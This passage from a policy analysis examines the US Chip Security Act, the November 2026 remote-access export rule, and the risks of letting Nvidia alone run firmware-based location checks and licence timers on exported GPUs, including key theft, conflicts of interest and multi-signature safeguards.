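The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they are a company's word and not a message signed by a GPU.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept a statement from Microsoft about a data center in Malaysia but require pings from a new neocloud nearby. Only the pings would likely need Nvidia software, and Fleet Intelligence might already be enough. The whole industry could therefore comply with the Act without any change to the HMC's firmware.

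In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the inspections are only "periodic". An operator who knows the date can move hardware before the inspector arrives, so Rehman wants random or short-notice visits. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the practical point is sound, and Commerce could address it in its regulations.

### Deadlines and discretion

The Act's timetable has become slower and its requirements more flexible, according to Rehman's comparison of the original bill with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Huizenga's amendment loosened one more requirement.

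| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports need a security mechanism | After 180 days | After 1 year | After 1 year |
| Companies must report failed checks | Yes, after 180 days | Yes, after 1 year | Only if Commerce decides so |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Must | May | May |

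If the president signed the June version in late December 2026, Commerce would have 210 days, until July 2027, to report to Congress on possible mechanisms. It would have to propose regulations by September and issue the final rule by December. The first assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028, and Commerce would then have up to two more years to require them.

Commerce would have a lot of freedom in how it applied the Act. The March version required exports to have a reliable mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires one only as far as it matches Commerce's own recommendations. Commerce could also waive any part of the Act if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and left US companies exposed to foreign chips that the Act doesn't cover. It would have to give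 Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. A Commerce Secretary who disliked location checks could probably keep the requirements mild without a waiver.

### GPUs exported before the Act

A product would need a mechanism when someone exports it, re-exports it to another country or transfers it within a foreign country. A server that reached Malaysia in 2025 and stays with the same owner for the same purpose would not need one. If the owner sold it to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect, the sale would count as a transfer and the server would need a mechanism. Some older machines would gradually get mechanisms this way, but only if their sellers obeyed the law.

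Commerce would also have the power to verify the owner and location of a product that "has been exported", which seems to include past exports. It could keep a record of each product's location and user. But its power to demand information for this record applies to products "being exported", in the present tense. For machines already exported, Commerce might have the right to check their owner and location but no clear right under the Act to make Nvidia or Dell hand over their sales records. The final wording could easily settle this.

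The Act's requirements would not cover GPUs in the United States, including the many that American hyperscalers run there.

### Does the Act ban kill switches?

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of an earlier version of the Act by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, claims that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. The June wording is weaker, stating that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a product's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The same list leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law unchanged.

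The Act would not require a kill switch, but it doesn't clearly stop Commerce from seeking one under another law. The 30-day slowdown would hinder a GPU's functionality much as a kill switch would, so Commerce could use the Act to require the monthly proof of location but would need another legal basis for the slowdown.

After a failed check, the GPUs would keep running at full speed. Commerce could require a report, investigate, and punish people and companies for violations under existing export law.

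### The Act's status on 4 December 2026

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. According to Eastland's report that day, congressional leaders had cleared it for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, but had not released the final text of the bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

A House committee voted 42 to 0 for the Act, according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the Senate's version of the NDAA would include the Act.

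The NDAA itself was stuck at the time. The Senate had failed to open debate on 14 July, in a 50–46 vote, because Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to the war with Iran. The House passed its own version 219–206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

In November, the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive renewed interest in the chip bills. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Trump administration was discussing the bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing at which Huang testified. Both chambers still had to pass the same text, and the president had to sign it.

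### "Potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and a sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

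Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. This is one lawmaker's recollection, and he wants the bill to pass. But his account became more believable less than three weeks later, when Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds. After that announcement, it would be hard to argue that no location check is feasible.

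Nvidia could easily afford location checks, but they could still fail against a dishonest operator. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a critique of the original bill, the Washington think tank CSIS estimated that a firmware update for the checks would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSIS was more worried about false signals, data centers with no internet connection and chips that operators leave switched off. It also warned that major changes to a chip take two to three years, while the bill set a 180-day deadline.

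The June version deals with some of these objections. It allows inspections at offline sites, gives Commerce a year and does not direct it to require physical changes for location checks. False signals remain a problem, particularly if the GPU doesn't sign the timed reply. The Action Fund notes that trade associations also want proof that the technology works at "a global deployment scale" before any mandate. Nobody could prove that without first deploying the technology widely. Commerce could start with a few high-risk countries, as the Act would allow.

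The industry also objects on commercial grounds. Executives expect mandatory tracking to discourage export deals, according to the Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip bills with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The Action Fund argues instead that the government can safely allow more exports if it can check where the chips are. Commerce's first report under the Act could recommend looser export controls for products with a mechanism, but the Act doesn't guarantee looser controls.

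### The November rule on remote access

BIS released its interim remote-access rule on 16 November 2026 to address Chinese companies' use of rented GPUs, which location checks can't detect.

The rule sets a limit in units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing speed used in export controls. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit applies in every country and counts linked data centers together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100 or H200 GPUs, or 94 eight-GPU servers. If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the limit is about 300 B200s, or just over four NVL72 racks.

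A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, because knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to another law firm's summary, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier has to resolve that warning sign before shipping.

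The rule also reaches GPUs that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it later rents more than the limit to a restricted customer. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS did this by giving operators a new legal duty, without changing any firmware. The duty relies on records of who the customers are, which neither the HMC nor Fleet Intelligence can supply.

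The rule might make some updates harder to deliver, because it covers software associated with the chips as well as the chips themselves. If that includes firmware for the GPU board, Nvidia could need a licence to send an update to a data center that it knows is over the limit. Commerce could then withhold firmware from an operator, but that would also block an update that contained the 30-day timer.

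The legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. BIS had also asked Congress for this authority, which suggests it doubted that it already had the power. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other chip bills cleared for the NDAA, contains provisions on remote access and could strengthen the government's position if it passes.

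### Foster's licence to operate

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Each processor would have to verify its licence before it could connect. Infobae contrasts this with the Chip Security Act, which would make it possible to locate chips but not to disable those that smugglers had diverted.

If someone secretly moved a server from Malaysia to Shanghai, it would fail or miss its next check under the Chip Security Act, and Commerce might learn of this and investigate. Foster's proposal is the only one of these measures that would restrict the hardware directly, because the GPUs would not connect without a valid licence.

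Press accounts do not make clear what "connect" means. If a GPU needed a licence only to join an outside network, a smuggler could still run it offline. If it needed one every time it started, offline data centers would need licences delivered as files. The licence would also have to expire, or a server that received one in Malaysia could keep using it in Shanghai. A 30-day licence tied to a location test would closely resemble the 30-day rule, but with a harsher penalty.

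Nvidia could build such a check into new GPUs, but for GPUs already in use it would face the same obstacles as with the timer. Foster could avoid those obstacles by limiting his bill to new products, but the GPUs already in China would then keep working.

Foster's party will have more power in the new Congress. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, so Foster would need either Trump's agreement or many Republican votes. Some colleagues also supported the Chip Security Act partly because it didn't require a kill switch, and he would be asking them to vote for something very similar to one.

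## What follows when one company holds this control?

If Nvidia alone implemented the 30-day rule, the rule would reach machines sooner and the government would have fewer companies to supervise. But a stolen key, a faulty release or a conflict of interest at Nvidia could weaken the rule on every machine at once. Several safeguards could limit these risks, but the one that would prevent Nvidia from approving firmware by itself is still a proposal.

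### The case for a single implementer

Nvidia could write one version of the timer for each generation of GPU board, and one fix would correct a bug on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco machines. If BIS instead asked 20 server makers to put the timer into their own host BMCs, it might have 20 versions to check, each with its own bugs, signing key and release schedule.

Variety would also help smugglers, who could order from whichever company had the weakest timer.

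Nvidia could move quickly because it already has a way to release firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding an offline licence to AI chips through an update that the chipmaker signs. If a release turns out to have a security flaw, one company can issue a corrected version and instruct owners to install it, both on the same day. If 20 server makers shared the code, a flaw could stay open for months at the slowest of them.

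The records would also be uniform. Dell might know its own customer but not the "customers' customers' customer" whom Huang blamed for smuggling, as quoted in AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*. If each GPU reported to one service under one identity, BIS could follow it through several owners, even if someone moved the board from a Dell server to a Cisco one.

The best argument for having Nvidia enforce compute rules is that it already holds the signing key. Giving enforcement to server makers would create more signing keys without removing Nvidia's, and a thief with Nvidia's key could damage GPUs whether or not they carried a timer. Nvidia already has most of the control it would hold under a compute rule, though the rule would add to it.

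### A stolen key or a faulty update

*Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security hardware in cars, describes how a manufacturer typically organises its keys. A root key authorises intermediate keys, which sign the firmware, and tamper-resistant devices protect these keys. Anyone who steals a signing key can still produce malicious firmware that a whole fleet of cars accepts as genuine.

A stolen Nvidia key would work much the same way on GPU boards, but the thief would still have to get his firmware installed. To sabotage a hyperscaler, he would need a login to its host BMCs or a way to slip the firmware into an official download. He would need neither for a smuggled server, because its holder would willingly install the firmware to remove the timer. Key theft therefore threatens the rule more directly than it threatens honest operators' machines. Nvidia could switch to a new key, but a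 board would keep accepting the old one until its operator installed firmware that rejected it.

Dividing the work among many companies would not clearly reduce the average damage from mistakes. Suppose each implementer has a 2 percent chance per year of releasing a seriously faulty update. If Nvidia is the only one, there is a 2 percent chance that every machine fails. With 20 implementers of equal size, the chance that at least one of them fails is much higher:

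1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

Each of those failures would affect only a twentieth of the machines, so the expected share affected is 2 percent in both cases. With a single implementer, however, failures are rare but affect everyone at once. This is usually worse than the same damage spread across smaller failures, because customers cannot move urgent work to machines that still run properly.

Nvidia could make a total failure less likely by releasing each update to a few machines first. Operators would also reduce the risk, since they decide when to install updates and large ones would probably run their own tests. Nvidia could also have servers renew their licences early. If every server renewed its 30-day licence after 20 days, each would always have at least 10 days left, and the licence service could be down for a week without slowing any of them.

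There is less protection against a release that helps smugglers. Even with the rollback protection in *Near-Term Enforcement*, a chip accepts any signed release above its stored minimum version. So if Nvidia signed a release with an exploitable flaw, the owner of any chip last updated before that release could install it at any later time and use the flaw.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

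Nvidia itself opposed kill switches on security grounds in 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that good security has several layers so that no single weakness can shut a system down, and that a kill switch is a deliberate single weakness.

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could read what the chip encrypted by using stored copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws that could let outsiders tamper with the system, and the government backdoor alone was enough to make users distrust it.

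Nvidia also distinguishes between software that customers choose and hardware they can't change. It supports monitoring tools and updates that customers know about and agree to, but compares a hardwired kill switch to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

This argument is strong against a secret command that turns GPUs off but weaker against the 30-day timer, which Nvidia would announce in advance and could correct in firmware. Customers still would not control the timer, and an attacker who kept the licence service down long enough would slow every GPU that had it.

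Nvidia can hardly object to the slowdown itself, because its own vGPU software does the same thing to unlicensed customers. The difference is that vGPU customers consent by choosing a licensed product. Consent is weaker under Nvidia's recent policy. A neocloud in Malaysia still installs the Fleet Intelligence agent itself, but it does so because Nvidia requires it.

### Nvidia would police its own sales

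Nvidia earns money from every GPU it sells, so it has a reason not to look too closely at its buyers. Its dealings with Megaspeed show how this can look from outside:

- In 2024 the US government began to investigate Megaspeed, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*.
- In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company.
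- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list.
- In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel contacted Commerce investigators for information about their inquiry. The New York Times reported this but found no evidence that Nvidia had influenced the outcome, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*.
- In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, as Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* recounts.

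Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a very large customer, only after the government had asked about that customer. Huang told the Senate committee that he learned of the no-sale listing "sometime later" and could not recall when. He maintains that his public statements were truthful, because Nvidia's investigations had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips.

Under a compute rule, the conflict would probably show up in smaller ways. Nvidia might accept a weak excuse for a missed location check, or delay reporting a customer with a large order pending. An outsider could mistake either for good customer service. Nvidia could also try to weaken the rule itself. In a transcript Hendrix published, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat and a harsh critic of Huang, said he had successfully lobbied to remove chip provisions from the previous year's defence bill.

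Moving the timer from Nvidia to server makers would not end the conflict of interest, because server makers have the same one. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other people with routing about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to China through a front company. They did not charge Supermicro, which says it was a victim. The co-founder's trial is due in March 2027.

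Nvidia also has reason to be careful. Reuters' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) reports that prosecutors are treating the company as a witness, not a target, a status it will want to keep. In November its board created an oversight committee for national security and export controls. Nvidia says the committee has three directors, meets at least quarterly and will hire outside experts. According to Business Standard, a new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board. These changes are improvements on paper, but everyone involved still answers to the company that makes the sales. They would be more convincing if someone outside Nvidia decided which customers had failed a check.

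### More dependence on one supplier

A monthly licence would be one more thing that customers could get only from Nvidia. A neocloud disputing prices with Nvidia might worry about its next renewal even if Nvidia never mentioned it.

Nvidia could also learn a lot about its customers' business from the checks. Jacobs reports that the monitoring software already records how heavily customers use their GPUs and memory, and how well the connections between machines perform. A supplier with those figures could often guess when a customer was about to need more GPUs, and negotiate accordingly.

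However, customers already depend on Nvidia for drivers, security fixes and new hardware, so the licence would add less dependence than it seems to. The 30-day rule also requires only the GPU's identity, its signed reply and the response time. A law could stop Nvidia from collecting anything more through the check, or from refusing a licence for commercial reasons.

#### Competition investigations

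Authorities in the United States, the European Union and China have looked into Nvidia's market power. Public accounts of these inquiries do not mention HGX boards, NVL72 racks or management firmware.

The American investigation is the broadest. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report, describes Justice Department questions about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and about whether it has pressured customers. The department has also asked how Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would affect competition. The investigation began under President Biden and may not lead to any action.

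Investigators have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a chip startup, in 2025. This line of questioning comes fairly close to hardware integration, but "networking equipment" could mean many products, so the article doesn't show that NVLink switches or whole racks are under investigation.

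In September 2023 the European Commission was informally collecting views on possible abuses in the GPU market, according to Euro2day's *Στο αντιμονοπωλιακό μικροσκόπιο της ΕΕ η Nvidia*, which cites Bloomberg. French officials were asking about Nvidia's prices and the chip shortage. The Commission's inquiry was at an early stage, with no formal case, and it is unclear how much further it has gone.

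China's market regulator opened its case in December 2024 over Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. According to Engadget's *Chinese regulators are investigating NVIDIA for potential antitrust violations*, China had approved the purchase on the condition that Nvidia give rivals information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of receiving it, and the regulator believes Nvidia broke these terms.

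A condition like that could matter for compute rules if it were applied to GPU boards, because a company building an independent controller for an HGX board would need this kind of technical information. No authority is known to have proposed such a condition for those boards.

### A control made for one rule can serve others

With the timer installed, a GPU would check only whether its licence was valid. Whoever ran the licence service would decide the reasons for refusing one. The service might begin by refusing servers that had failed a location test, and later refuse operators that were behind on their payments, or a country in a dispute with the US government. None of these changes would need new firmware, so an operator that had agreed only to the first rule could not avoid the later ones by refusing an update.

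Further updates could add new kinds of restriction. *Near-Term Enforcement* notes that another firmware update could turn its licence into a more detailed control on how people use the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests, for example, that firmware could forbid training across more than 16 GPUs, or allow training only on models that an international authority has approved. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) expects location reporting to support export controls first, and says it might later support agreements that reserve advanced hardware for developers who meet certain standards.

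Fleet Intelligence has already changed its purpose once, from an optional maintenance tool to a location check that Nvidia requires of foreign neoclouds.

Supporters see this flexibility as an advantage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls for rules that governments can update as AI develops, so that outdated ones do not pile up. It also lists "irrevocably allowed workloads" among possible basic rules, meaning uses that nobody could forbid later.

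Congress could write a similar limit into law by naming the only permitted reasons for refusing a licence, though a later Congress could repeal it. A limit in the firmware might last longer, but only if the device rejected any update that removed it. Petrie and Aarne point out that an update can change how a device accepts later updates, so whoever controls the updates could also remove the limit.

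### China's questions about backdoors

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator wanted Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" and hand over supporting documents. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) describes these documents as proof materials.

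TRT World (2025) quotes the regulator's two reasons: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. The public documentation is consistent with that, since it describes no way for Nvidia to access a GPU without permission. The regulator may have read American proposals for chip features as descriptions of existing ones.

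Its suspicion had some basis, however, as Nvidia's location software came to light within five months. Software experts told Reuters that such checks need not make a chip less secure, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. But technical soundness would hardly reassure a Chinese buyer who worries about American control.

### Have buyers moved to other chips?

There is little evidence that distrust has driven customers away from Nvidia, though many people predict it will. CSIS warns that buyers may turn to suppliers in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel because their chips would come with fewer political conditions. It compares GPUs with the American F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly over US control through the aircraft's software. The warning is reasonable, but CSIS does not measure any loss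 of chip sales, and the comparison is weakened by the fact that air forces have other jets to choose from. CTILS' *Experts* (2025) reports a similar prediction from China that confirmed backdoors would badly hurt Nvidia's business worldwide, though nobody has confirmed any.

China's purchases are hard to interpret because the government influences them. In December 2025, after Washington had agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200, Beijing summoned Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they wanted. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*, it was also considering limits on the chip's use to reduce China's reliance on American GPUs. If Beijing imposed limits and sales then fell, the drop would reflect its policy and be weak evidence of what the companies preferred.

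However, people who take legal risks to smuggle Nvidia GPUs presumably aren't deterred much by rumours of a backdoor. They might be deterred more by a GPU that would certainly slow down after 30 days.

Nvidia's location requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States but not to American ones, so comparing their purchases will offer a better test of whether distrust of Nvidia affects sales. If foreign neoclouds begin to buy a larger share of their accelerators from other companies and American neoclouds do not, distrust would be one plausible reason. Foreign neoclouds' choice may be limited, though, because the Chip Security Act would impose similar checks on AMD's exports. The Act would not cover Huawei's chips, but Huawei makes far fewer of them.

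### Safeguards and the five powers

The main safeguards differ in which of Nvidia's powers they would limit.

| Safeguard | Power it affects | What it would change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published firmware | Writing | Outsiders could read the timer's code | Exists for the Fleet Intelligence agent; a proposal for a timer |
| Independent audit | Writing and signing | Outsiders would test each version before Nvidia signed it | Exists for some other parts of Nvidia's business; a proposal for a timer |
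| Customer consent | Installing | The operator could refuse the timer | Exists, but conditions of sale weaken it |
| Several signatures | Signing | Nvidia could no longer approve firmware alone | Proposal |
| Separate verifier | Operating and withholding | Another body would run the location test and issue licences | Exists for some inspections; a proposal for licences |

Publishing the firmware's source code would help only if outsiders could confirm that it matched the firmware on the board. They would need to build it themselves and get the same file that Nvidia had signed. Otherwise Nvidia could publish a harmless version and sign a different one.

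An audit could cover code that Nvidia prefers to keep secret. Nvidia says it is committed to outside security checks, and its *Security and Compliance* lists several certifications. They include two customs programmes and a cloud security questionnaire, none of which would test a timer in GPU firmware. CSIS proposes that NIST, the US government's standards institute, review the technology before Congress makes any control in the chip mandatory. This would be a useful start, but a single review could not cover later updates.

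The need for customer consent protects honest operators, but it is also the main reason a retrofit might fail. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest that their proposed guarantee processors could address this by blocking a chip unless its operator regularly installed an update, for example every three months. The operator could still refuse, but would lose the use of the chip.

#### Several keys instead of one

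Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept an update only if *k* of *n* named parties approve it. For example, Nvidia, BIS, an allied government, a testing laboratory and a representative of operators could each hold a key, and any three of the five could approve an update. If each key had a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts were unrelated, the chance of at least three being stolen that year would be about 1 in 100,000. A skilled state hacker might use the same method against all five, so the real benefit would be smaller. Requiring all five signatures would make theft even harder, but any one party could then block an urgent security fix.

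The parties would also have to trust one another's records. A signature proves that someone signed an update, but Petrie and Aarne note that proving nobody secretly signed another version would probably take hardware evidence from every device that holds the key.

On boards already in use, Nvidia would have to sign the update that ended its sole control. Its HMC package already updates the external roots of trust, so an update might be able to make them require several signatures. But a check built permanently into a chip would still accept Nvidia's signature alone.

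#### Who decides that a server has failed?

A separate verifier would deal most directly with Nvidia's conflict of interest. This has a precedent in physical inspection, where BIS agents and Singaporean police checked Megaspeed's site themselves in June 2025. Under the 30-day rule, BIS or an independent body could run the landmark servers and issue the licences. Nvidia would supply the firmware and the reference values for checking attestations, but it could not overlook a missed deadline by a good customer.

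This would give the verifier the power to withhold licences. If the verifier were BIS, some foreign customers might be less comfortable than before. Nvidia at least wants to keep selling to them, while the US government might refuse a licence to get its way in an unrelated dispute.

Other countries would find control by an international body easier to accept. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would let a quorum of states set the rules, so that no single government could change them. That suits an agreement in which rivals restrict themselves equally, but an export rule meant to keep chips out of China could hardly give Beijing a vote. Shared control might therefore reassure Malaysia or Germany, but it would do little to address the Chinese regulator's complaint.
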